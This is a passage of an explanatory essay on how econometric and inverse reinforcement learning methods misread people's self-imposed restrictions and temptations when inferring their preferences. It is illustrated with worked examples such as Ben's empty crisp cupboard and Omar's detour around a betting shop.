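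If the researcher treated the two as one group and used their average chance of having crisps at home, the rule would differ between towns, which breaks the first assumption. Suppose people like Carla have crisps 90 per cent of the time and people like Ben 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent in a town with equal numbers of each, and about 23 per cent in a town with five Bens for every Carla.

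A cupboard with only nuts causes a further problem. Everyone who has one eats nuts, so by Wang's second assumption everyone must be equally likely to have one, whatever their tastes. The share of such cupboards would also have to be the same in every town. An observer could check this and would probably find that the share varies.

### What the empty cupboard is worth

Suppose an observer overcame all these difficulties and learned that Ben would eat crisps on 73 per cent of evenings if he had them. The observer could predict how often Ben would eat crisps if a flatmate filled the cupboard with them, but would still be wrong about whether Ben would welcome it.

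None of these models gives a menu a value of its own, as Dora's restaurant menus had, so they still count extra crisps as a benefit to Ben. Correcting the mistake about the menu has raised that benefit from 0.13 units, when the observer thought that he disliked crisps, to $\ln(e^0 + e^1)$, or about 1.3, which makes the estimate of his welfare ten times worse.

Sufficient sets can't help with this, because Crawford and colleagues designed them so that the process that produced the menu, including Ben's decision to clear his cupboard, drops out of the calculation. Manski's sum can include that decision in $Q(C)$. A researcher could replace $Q(C)$ with a model of how people choose their menus, such as Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, and an empty cupboard would then count as evidence about what Ben wants. But Ana's cupboard has no crisps either, and the researcher would still need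 some way to tell that hers is empty for a different reason.

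## How does inverse reinforcement learning misread a restriction?

The econometric methods mostly deal with single purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning also covers behaviour that takes many steps, such as a walk home or an evening online. The menu then consists of whole courses of action, and observers can easily misjudge what was on it because nobody records everything a person could have done.

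### The menu in the denominator

Omar walks home from work. The High Street takes 10 minutes but passes a betting shop where he has lost a lot of money. Park Road takes 12 minutes and the canal path 15. He has decided never to use the High Street, and he takes Park Road every day.

The usual model applies the softmax rule to whole *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a trajectory $\xi$:

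$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} e^{R(\xi')}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along the trajectory $\xi$, and the menu $\Xi$ is the set of all trajectories possible from the starting point. The menu affects the result only through the denominator $Z$.

If Omar cared only about time, and each minute reduced a route's reward by one unit, the model would predict that he takes the High Street on 88 per cent of days, Park Road on 12 per cent and the canal on fewer than 1 per cent. A program that includes all three routes in $Z$ will therefore infer that he dislikes the High Street, just as the observer with the wrong menu inferred that Ben disliked crisps. If $\Xi$ left out the High Street, walking times alone would give Park Road a probability of 95 per cent.

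### A robot with the wrong menu

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a robot that assumes a shopper noticed both packets of peanuts, and so concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. They used simulations to measure how much harm such mistakes do.

A simulated person shows a robot how to cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. The robot knows that reaching the goal is worth 2 units, but it has to learn how bad lava is and whether extra steps are good or bad. The person demonstrates the best route on their menu. The robot interprets this route once using the person's actual menu and once using a wrong one, and plans its own route each time. *Regret* is how much less reward the robot gets with the wrong menu than with the right one, measured by the person's true reward function. It is negative if the wrong menu leads to a better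 route.

Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of wrong menu, with 24 cases of each. In each class's label, the letter shows whether the person's menu included the best route on the two menus combined, and the number shows how the robot's assumed menu differed from the person's.

| Class | Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's assumed menu | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
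| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong menu often made no difference. The regrets in classes A1 and A2 cancel out exactly, because if the robot and the person swap menus, the person still demonstrates the same route and the robot gains whatever it lost before. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero whenever the person would choose the same route from either menu and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

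The average for B3 is much higher, largely because of a few extreme cases with regret as high as 24.7. The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's assumed menu. In one example, the person has only two routes, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the alternatives were shorter and had less lava, so it infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

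Freedman and colleagues also tested a mistake that could easily happen in practice. In a fifth grid, the person assumes that a route has to end at the goal, so they never consider one that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere, and instead demonstrate a long route through lava. The robot assumes that they considered the lava-free route and rejected it. The regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal, although the robot had wrongly added only one route to the person's options.

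### Which of these errors does self-restriction cause?

An observer who treats options a person has removed as still available makes an A2 error if the best option is still on the person's menu, and a B2 error if the person removed it. Which error the observer makes about Ben depends on whether we take his reward function to match the limit he set or his lapse. The limit reflects lasting value, by which nuts are better than crisps, so the best snack is still in his cupboard and the error is A2. But if we go by the lapse, the best snack is the one he would take if he had both. That is crisps, which he has removed, so the error is B2.

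Error A2 can cause harm when Ben makes the final choice. A robot that treats the missing crisps as an option he refused will infer that nuts are better for him, which is correct by lasting value. It would do well if it chose his snack for him, as the simulated robot chooses its own route across the grid. But if it only did the shopping, it would rate buying crisps and leaving the choice to Ben as nearly harmless.

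The averages in the table are also a poor guide to self-made menus. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew menus at random, whereas people remove options because of their preferences. Self-restriction makes the person's menu smaller than the observer assumes much more often than it makes it larger, so the errors don't cancel out. The average for B2 comes from only 24 cases, which varied widely, so the true average could be close to zero.

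Self-restriction can also cause a B3 error if the observer overlooks an option the person still has. Petra is trying to snack less, so she has cleared her kitchen of everything except rice cakes and crispbread. She doesn't much like either, but she prefers the rice cakes and eats one. A robot that thinks she chose it over yoghurt and fruit, and doesn't know about the crispbread, will rank rice cakes highest of the three snacks it considers, though they are her least favourite of those three.

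Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large menu, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. That would help a little with Petra, because a robot whose menu included crispbread would correctly learn that she prefers rice cakes to crispbread. But in Ben's case, assuming a large menu causes the error.

### Inferring the restriction

Another approach is to fix the reward and infer the menu. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer already knows the person's basic aim, such as getting home quickly. The observer then looks for *constraints*, meaning forbidden situations or actions, that would best explain the observed behaviour. If a set of constraints $C$ forbids none of the $N$ observed trajectories, the probability of seeing them is

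$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of observed trajectories, and $Z(C)$ sums over only the trajectories that $C$ permits. The reward is fixed, so the observer can make the data more probable only by shrinking $Z(C)$. It shrinks most when $C$ forbids whatever the person would probably have done otherwise. Forbidding the High Street makes each of Omar's walks along Park Road about 8 times as probable, and ten such walks about a billion times as probable. Forbidding the canal path barely changes these probabilities, because he would hardly ever have used it.

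Forbidding both would fit best. In general, the data are most probable if the observer assumes that everything the person did not do was forbidden. To avoid inferring too many constraints, Scobee and Sastry add one at a time, starting with the one that rules out the behaviour with the highest total probability, and stop when the fit barely improves. In a simulated grid, this method missed a ban on one diagonal move because hardly anyone would have made that move anyway. For the same reason, it would miss Ana's decision to keep no crisps at home.

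In another test of the method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method interpreted their walks using a reward function inferred from people crossing the empty floor. It correctly detected an obstacle in the middle but also marked three squares that were not part of it.

An observer could look for a new self-imposed restriction in the same way, by learning what Omar wanted before his decision and checking which routes he later stopped using. This works only if nothing else changed. If he used to take the High Street for a bakery that has since closed, the observer might infer the same restriction.

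Scobee and Sastry's method also requires every observed trajectory to respect the constraint. If Omar walks past the betting shop once, the observer can no longer infer that the High Street is off limits, however many days he has avoided it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes *soft constraints*, which allow some violations as long as the average stays under a limit. A soft constraint could allow for that walk but, as with Ben's birthday crisps, the observer still couldn't tell whether Omar had broken his rule or the rule had always allowed exceptions.

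### Constraint or dislike?

Constraints, like rewards, often can't be uniquely identified from behavior. Liu and colleagues point out that different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, Omar could be avoiding the betting shop, the bank next door or the whole street.

A dislike could also explain Omar's route. In Liu and colleagues' example, someone always takes the second-shortest path, and an observer can explain this by assuming that a point on the shortest path is either off limits or penalized. Both explanations predict the same route until the environment changes. If Omar always takes the route that feels shortest, a dislike worth 3 minutes would make the High Street feel like 13 minutes, so he would prefer Park Road at 12. If roadworks lengthened Park Road to 14 minutes, the dislike would lead him to switch to the High Street, whereas a constraint would keep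 him on Park Road. Someone serious about avoiding a betting shop will probably stay on the longer route.

Such tests are easier to interpret when the observer knows what the person is trying to do. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can fit the same behaviour, which is why most methods treat the reward as known. This assumption is still common. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem as recovering a constraint from someone who maximises a known reward. Its method can combine data from several tasks with different rewards but a shared constraint. Omar would provide this kind of data if he avoided the High Street on his way to work, the gym and his mother's house.

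*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for seeking out informative demonstrations, since existing methods may need many of them. An observer might similarly ask Omar to start from a place where the only short route home passes the betting shop. But people may not want an observer to test their restrictions, and Omar could lapse if the test sends him past the shop.

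### Restrictions that people want to keep

Even if one of these methods correctly finds that Omar never uses the High Street, the observer still doesn't know whether he would like to be able to. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular car may be unable to accelerate faster than 4 m/s². The method treats both limits alike, as constraints. It would treat Omar's decision the same way as a court order banning him from the street or a fear of a dog that lives there.

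Omar might be glad if someone moved the dog, but not if someone persuaded him to start using the High Street again. The model can't represent this difference because, like the econometric models, it assigns no value to the menu itself. A helper that tried to maximise the model's reward function would value the end of Omar's restriction at 2 minutes a day.

This matters less when a program uses the constraint only to limit its own behaviour. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) shows a quadcopter reaching its goal under a learned constraint against collisions, which nobody wants to lift. Likewise, a route planner that had learned Omar's restriction would keep sending him along Park Road, as he wishes. But it would still do so if he stopped caring about the betting shop, as Miriam stopped caring about her vow.

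To explain Omar's detour, the observer needs a model in which he might go into the shop even though he thinks he shouldn't. Some learners that model temptation include this possibility. Adding the harm from gambling to the reward is not enough. If the reward counted a bet as a large loss, the model would predict that Omar would walk past the shop without going in, and his detour would still look like a waste of 2 minutes.

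### How small errors become large ones

The assumed menu is part of the observer's *behavioural model*, an account of how preferences lead to behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which mistakes in this model still let an observer with unlimited data learn the right reward function.

They found that an observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't safely make any mistake about how the person chooses. The softmax rule allows some error. If the observer sets $\beta$ to 1 when it is really 3, the inferred gap between Ana's apple and her crisps will be three times too large, but the ranking will be correct. If the observer only wants to know which action is best in each situation, the person just has to take every action sometimes and the best one most often. Judged by lasting value, Ben doesn't meet this condition when there are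 crisps in the house, since he takes the worse snack on 73 per cent of evenings.

The standard models all fail when they are wrong about what a person's actions lead to, and self-imposed restrictions often cause such mistakes. After Nils blocks video sites, clicking on a video brings up a warning page. An observer who doesn't know about the block will see that he rarely clicks and conclude that he doesn't care for videos.

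In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then asked how large the resulting errors can be. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both functions rank all courses of action in the same order. If the observer is even slightly wrong about what actions lead to, or about how much the person discounts future rewards, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the inferred and true reward functions are nearly unrelated.

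A calculation for Nils shows how a tiny mistake can have a large effect. Suppose watching a video is worth 0.5 units to him, the warning page costs him 1 unit, and his blocker fails on 1 per cent of clicks. A click is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.985 on average. Now suppose an observer correctly infers this value from how rarely he clicks, and also knows how much the warning page annoys him, but thinks the blocker fails on 2 per cent of clicks. The observer calculates the value of a video, $v$, from

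$$0.02v - 0.98 = -0.985$$

This gives $v = -0.25$, so the observer concludes that Nils dislikes videos. Nils rarely gets to see a video, so his clicks contain very little information about how much he likes them, and a small mistake about the blocker can outweigh that information.

These results concern what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of the worst cases might disappear if the observer considered only a limited set of reward functions that included the true one. An observer could reasonably assume, for instance, that people who block video sites don't dislike videos. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data. For Nils, the obvious data to add first would be the settings of his blocker.

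### Separating wants from mistakes

Even perfect knowledge of people's restrictions would not be enough to infer their preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who can predict exactly what a person will do in every situation. The observer wants to separate this behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

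Suppose the observer knows that Ben clears his cupboard every Sunday and eats crisps whenever they are within reach. The observer could explain this in at least five ways.

| What Ben wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To eat nuts | He plans well but gives in when he can reach crisps |
| To eat crisps | He chooses well in the moment but clears his cupboard out of needless worry |
| To do exactly what he does | He never makes a mistake |
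| To do the opposite of what he does | He always makes the worst choice |
| Nothing in particular | He follows fixed habits |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching Ben for longer can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to deal with this sort of problem, doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce Ben's behaviour. Once it does, it takes only a few more lines to specify that he wants to do exactly what he does, or that he wants nothing and acts from habit. The explanation that he wants nuts but gives in to temptation is probably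 longer, because it also has to specify how strongly crisps tempt him and how well he foresees this. An explanation in which he wants the opposite and his planner reverses every decision would produce the same behaviour and be almost the same length as that one.

Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the sensible explanation is always longer than the absurd ones. They also don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an observer needs some of them, because behaviour alone can't supply them.

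Gul and Pesendorfer's theory relies on an assumption of this kind. To measure how much the burger tempted Dora, it assumes that her choice of restaurant in the morning reflected what she wanted. An observer who thought she worried too much in the morning and chose sensibly at lunch could explain the same choices without temptation. For Ben, the equivalent assumption is that he is thinking clearly on Sunday, when he clears the cupboard. Asking him may help, but the observer then has to assume that his answer is reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

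## Can an observer tell that someone is avoiding temptation?

Omar's detour makes sense if he expects to go into the betting shop whenever he walks past it. An observer can include this possibility in the model of his behaviour. Doing so supplies some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are needed. But the observer then has to specify how temptation affects people's choices and whether they expect it.

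### Two walks to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built such a model for simulated people who cross a small grid to find lunch. Like Ainslie, they assume hyperbolic discounting, so a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ is worth $A/(1+kD)$ now.

Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. When she reaches the donut shop, she goes in. If she plans well, no fixed preference explains this walk, because an identical shop is closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the donuts on her way to the café.

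For example, suppose donuts are worth 6, the café is worth 10, and $k$ is 1 per step. The nearer donut shop is 6 steps away, the farther one is 7, and the café is 9 by the short route. At the start, the café has a discounted value to Alice of 10/10 = 1 and the nearer donuts 6/7, or about 0.86, so she heads for the café. At the door of the farther donut shop, the donuts have a value of 6, while the café, two steps further on, has a discounted value of only about 3.3.

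Alice is naive and doesn't foresee this. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she would end up getting donuts on the short route, so that route is worth 6/8 = 0.75 to her. A 10-step route that avoids both donut shops is worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91, so she takes it.

With these numbers, Beth's detour shows that the café is worth between 9.4 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would go to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she could take the short route and trust herself to walk past the donuts. But if someone closed the longer route, she would go to the nearer donut shop, and an observer who saw only that walk would conclude that she preferred donuts.

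### Inferring tastes and self-control together

In Evans and colleagues' model, walkers choose by the softmax rule. When a walker plans ahead, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, after a delay of $d$ steps, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $U$ is undiscounted utility, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. Every walker sets $d$ to 0 when acting. A naive walker predicts $a'$ using a delay of $d+1$, as though the donuts would still seem distant when she reached them. A sophisticated walker predicts $a'$ using a delay of 0, the delay she will use when she gets there.

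The observer doesn't know which kind of walker this is, so Evans and colleagues consider many possible walkers, each with its own utilities, value of $k$, noise level, beliefs about which places are open, and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). They calculate how likely each one would be to take the observed route, then use Bayes' rule to infer all these properties together. If Alice knows which places are open, the two main explanations left for her walk are that she is naive and somewhat prefers the café, or that her choices are very erratic.

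In an example from Evans and colleagues, one person has lunch three times, choosing donuts twice and taking Beth's long route to the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

One detour can outweigh two donut lunches as evidence of what someone prefers. For example, someone who prefers donuts might buy them 95 per cent of the time at the first two lunches and make the detour only 2 per cent of the time at the third. Someone who prefers the café but is prone to temptation might buy donuts half the time and make the detour 40 per cent of the time. Two donut lunches followed by a detour would then be about 5.5 times as likely for the second person (0.5² × 0.4 against 0.95² × 0.02). If the donut lover's choices were noisier, with donuts bought 90 per cent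 of the time and the detour made 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.2. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' figure rises above 0.59 when they assume that high noise is less likely.

### Do people interpret the walks in the same way?

Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judgement. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing her go directly to the café twice. They knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. Of four explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

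People mentioned temptation less often without this background. In a second experiment, 31 people wrote explanations of a walk like Alice's and 40 of a walk like Beth's. Temptation was still a common explanation, but mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common in people's answers and ranked higher in the model. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop on her route, found it closed and settled for the café. A stranger who saw Omar on Park Road might also think he didn't know the High Street was quicker.

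In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Even close agreement would show only that the model reasons about temptation as people do, and people could be wrong. Evans and colleagues say finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for future work.

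### How a wrong explanation can predict well

Temptation can also make people look indifferent to things they care about. Rosa has ten days to apply for a course that is worth 3 units to her. The form takes 1 unit of effort, and she applies on the last day. An observer who ignores temptation might model each day as a softmax choice, with $\beta$ at 1, between applying and not applying. If applying is worth 2 units net of effort, the model gives a 12 per cent probability that she puts it off on any one day. If it is worth −0.5, the probability is 62 per cent. After nine days of delay, the evidence favours the lower value by a factor of nearly 3 million. Her application on the tenth day reduces this by a factor of only about 2.3, so the observer remains convinced that she hardly cares about the course.

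Now suppose that Rosa counts all later costs and benefits at 80 per cent of their value. Applying today is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 to her, while applying tomorrow seems worth 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6. If she is naive, she will put it off until the last day and then apply. She would do the same for any course worth more than 1.25 units, so an observer who sees her delay for nine days learns almost nothing about how much she wants the course.

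An observer can't always find the right explanation for someone's choices by checking which one predicts best. Suppose Omar walks home 250 times in a year, always along Park Road except on the one day when roadworks close it. That day he takes the canal path, although the High Street is quicker. An observer who thinks he likes Park Road, and otherwise wants to get home fast, will predict 249 of the 250 walks correctly. Another observer understands that he is avoiding the betting shop on the High Street, but wrongly expects him to go that way on the five evenings when the shop is shut, and so predicts only 245 correctly. A navigation app that relied on the explanation that predicted more walks would direct Omar past the betting shop the next time Park Road closed.

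### What deadlines can't reveal

Rosa may also have had a good reason to wait, such as hoping for a quieter day. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked whether an observer who sees only when people finish tasks can separate such reasons from *present bias*, the extra weight people give to the present. In their model, $\beta$ is the weight on everything in the future (0.8 for Rosa), and $\delta$ is a further discount for each period of delay. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the softmax rule. The payoff from doing the task varies from day to day, and the observer never sees it.

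In one example, a person with no present bias must act once within five days. Each day's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Waiting until the fifth day yields an average of 0, so on the fourth day the person acts if the payoff is above 0, which happens half the time. Waiting on the third day yields an average of 0.25, because the person can take a positive payoff on the fourth day or otherwise wait for the fifth. Working backwards like this gives the probability that the person acts on each day, if they haven't already.

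| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of acting | 26% | 30% | 37.5% | 50% | 100% |

The rise towards the deadline comes entirely from having fewer chances left to get a better day, though it looks like procrastination. Heidhues and Strack imagine an analyst who knows these probabilities exactly, along with $\delta$ and the mean and spread of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for the payoff distribution. The analyst's estimate of $\beta$ falls between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the assumed shape, although the true value is 1. Some of the wrong shapes fit so well that the analyst would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

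They prove that this problem is general. Their proof covers any pattern in which the probability of finishing, for someone who hasn't finished yet, never falls as the deadline approaches and never reaches 0 or 1. If the person is either sophisticated or fully naive, some distribution of payoffs produces exactly that pattern for practically any $\beta$ and $\delta$. Without further assumptions about the payoffs, the observer can't narrow $\beta$ even to a range.

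The observer could learn more by asking each day how much the person would pay to keep the option of waiting. As the chances of a better day run out, this option loses value more slowly for someone with present bias than for someone without it. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five days of answers provide almost no information about $\beta$, but twenty days determine it closely if the observer knows $\delta$.

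Another approach is to assume that something changes what a person can expect later without affecting the payoff from acting today. For Rosa, this might be a notice that the application website will be slow next week. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that such assumptions usually identify $\beta$ and $\delta$ for sophisticated people. But the estimates are imprecise because these assumptions make little use of preference reversals, which distinguish present bias.

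### How far to trust the 0.59

Heidhues and Strack's result is a reason to be careful with Evans and colleagues' posterior probabilities. Evans and colleagues can estimate a preference for the café because they assume that the person's utilities stay the same across lunches and that any other variation is softmax noise. If tastes could vary in any way, the person might have made the detour on a day when they wanted vegetables and some exercise, much as Ines's snack orders in Strack and Taubinsky's theory could reflect changing appetites. The figure of 0.59 therefore depends on the model's assumptions. More lunches would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether those assumptions were right.

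Beth's detour can still be evidence that she is avoiding temptation, because the theorem is about the timing of tasks, not the choice of route. Beth walked further to avoid the donut shop, whereas people who finish a task late may have done nothing to restrict themselves.

Even knowing someone's type and how they discount would not be enough to recover their tastes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (+30). With hyperbolic discounting and $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. But once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a naive person buys the membership and then goes home without exercising.

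But someone who simply enjoys owning a membership, dislikes exercise and gets no benefits from it could do the same. If buying is again worth 1 at the start and exercising is again worth −1 at the gym, even the softmax probabilities are identical. Only the first person would be better off if somebody got them to exercise. The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments when people don't discount at a constant rate. Even unlimited data about what such people do can't show what they would do if they discounted consistently.

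A further assumption can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from van der Laan and colleagues under which an observer can identify rewards exactly. The observer must know a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. The gym example doesn't meet this condition, because the benefits of exercise follow automatically and the person has no alternative at that point.

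People's types may also change. After a few lunches of donuts, Alice might learn to take Beth's route, and a model that assumes a fixed type would have trouble with her early walks. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer rewards from people who are still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their theory assumes that learners gradually get better at pursuing a reward, so it would fit Alice only if learning to avoid donuts counts as improvement.

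### Paying to have worse options

People's choices to restrict their own options give an observer evidence that isn't available from the timing of their tasks. But even a self-imposed deadline is hard to interpret. Heidhues and Strack prove that if payoffs come from the same distribution every day, a person with the kind of present bias they model never wants an earlier deadline, however well that person foresees their own delays. Students who set themselves early deadlines must therefore expect conditions to change or have preferences that the model doesn't cover.

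For example, suppose a compulsory job costs 0.9 units today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after, and a sophisticated person counts later costs at half their value. Tomorrow, waiting will seem to cost only 0.75, so the person will put the job off until the third day. Today, doing the job on the third day also seems to cost 0.75, but doing it tomorrow seems to cost only 0.5, so the person gains from setting a deadline for tomorrow.

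Heidhues and Strack also show that a sophisticated person may want to make every outcome worse. Suppose someone who counts later payoffs at one-eighth of their value will have two days to accept a payoff, which each day is 1.5 with a probability of three-quarters and 0.25 otherwise. On the first day, waiting will seem worth only about 0.15, so the person will accept even 0.25, and the average payoff is 1.19. A charge of 0.125 on whatever the person accepts reduces the low payoff to 0.125, slightly less than waiting will then seem worth, so the person will reject it on the first day and wait. The average payoff after the charge rises to 1.30. In this model, wanting such a charge shows that a person expects to have a self-control problem, because someone who expected none would never want it.

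### What two meal boxes can reveal

Choices can similarly reveal foresight when the first purchase determines what a person can choose later. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, worked out what an observer can learn from such choices without seeing the person's plans. In their analysis, the person can have any stable, consistent ranking of outcomes at the first choice and any other such ranking at the second.

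In a concrete version of one of their abstract examples, Sam orders either a red or a blue meal box every Saturday and eats one item from it on Wednesday. Both boxes always contain curry and pizza. The red box also contains cake in the first week, and the blue box does in the second.

| Week | Red box | Blue box | What Sam does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry, pizza, cake | Curry, pizza | Orders blue, eats curry |
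| 2 | Curry, pizza | Curry, pizza, cake | Orders red, eats curry |

Suppose Sam is naive and orders whichever box contains the meal he most wants on Saturday. In the first week, he planned to eat a meal from the blue box when every red meal was also available, so he ranked that blue meal above all the red ones. In the second week, he ordered the red box when the same blue meal was still available, so he ranked some red meal above it. No single ranking fits both choices, so Sam cannot be naive. The same argument rules out the possibility that his preferences never change.

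The choices make sense if Sam is sophisticated and expects to eat the cake whenever it is in the box. He must have expected this in at least one of the two weeks. If he had expected to eat curry from either box even with cake available, his first order would show that he prefers blue curry to red, and his second would show the opposite.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn this reasoning into general tests. A person isn't naive if there is a set of occasions where every option left open by their first purchases was also available, on at least one of those occasions, through a purchase they turned down. To test for sophistication, the observer infers what the person would have chosen later after a different first purchase, using what they chose from the same or a larger set of options on another occasion. The person isn't sophisticated if the resulting preferences form a cycle. When all the first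 purchases differ, behaviour that passes either test fits the corresponding model.

The reverse is also possible. If the extra item were salad, and Sam always ordered the box that contained it but ate curry from the red box and pizza from the blue one, he couldn't be sophisticated, but he could be naive, having planned to eat salad both times.

These tests need far weaker assumptions than Evans and colleagues' posterior, but they still require Sam's preferences to stay the same from week to week. If he just likes to alternate suppliers, the observer can't infer anything about cake from his two orders. The observer also has to know what was in the box he didn't order. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think their tests are better suited to laboratory experiments than to surveys. They also criticise Blow, Browning and Crawford's earlier test for household surveys, which checks whether spending satisfies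 certain equations implied by sophisticated behaviour. They show that for some patterns of prices, any spending can satisfy those equations.

### Reading an empty cupboard

A robot that arrives in Ben's kitchen may not have seen him make any choices. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that it can still learn from how he has arranged the kitchen. If a room contains an unbroken vase that people could easily have knocked over, they have probably taken care to avoid breaking it.

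Their method considers the different ways in which people could have produced the present state $s_0$, and adds up the probabilities of these pasts for each possible reward function $\theta$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the reward function that makes the present state most probable, allowing for how plausible each function was beforehand. In simulated tests, a robot using this method walked around a vase that its instructions didn't mention, and picked apples after finding some already in a basket.

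Suppose the robot thinks Ben is equally likely to dislike crisps, like Ana, to be tempted by them, as he in fact is, or to enjoy them without regret, like Carla. Ana and Ben never have crisps at home, while Carla has none on one day in ten. If the robot finds no crisps in Ben's kitchen, the probability that he is like Carla falls from 33 to about 5 per cent. He remains equally likely to dislike crisps or to be tempted by them, at about 48 per cent each.

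Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in one of their tests. A toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing from the room. The method inferred that the person wanted the train to run but also that they didn't want batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished between these explanations. It couldn't infer that the person had used up something valuable to get something else they wanted. An empty cupboard is also ambiguous, since Ben could have thrown the crisps away or eaten them all.

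The inference also depends on what could have happened before the robot arrived. In another test, the robot learned nothing about a vase that was nowhere near the person's route, and later broke it. If crisps could not have got into Ben's kitchen, their absence would be equally uninformative. But if a flatmate brought some home every week, an empty cupboard would show that somebody was eating them or getting rid of them. Shah and colleagues found that assuming a longer past strengthened conclusions about what people avoid, such as breaking vases, but made the robot less likely to learn that they wanted apples, because someone who had picked only two in a long time apparently didn't want them much.

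Despite these problems, the method has an advantage over most of the econometric and inverse reinforcement learning methods. Its reward function evaluates states of the home, so it can give an empty cupboard a value of its own. A robot that learned this would leave the cupboard empty, which would suit both Ana and Ben. But it would infer that Ben simply likes empty cupboards, and might treat even crisps in a locked box that he couldn't open as undesirable. The method also assumes that people choose by a softmax rule with no temptation. A designer could represent Ben's reason for emptying the cupboard by replacing this rule with Evans and colleagues' sophisticated walker, but the ambiguities in their model would then apply here too.

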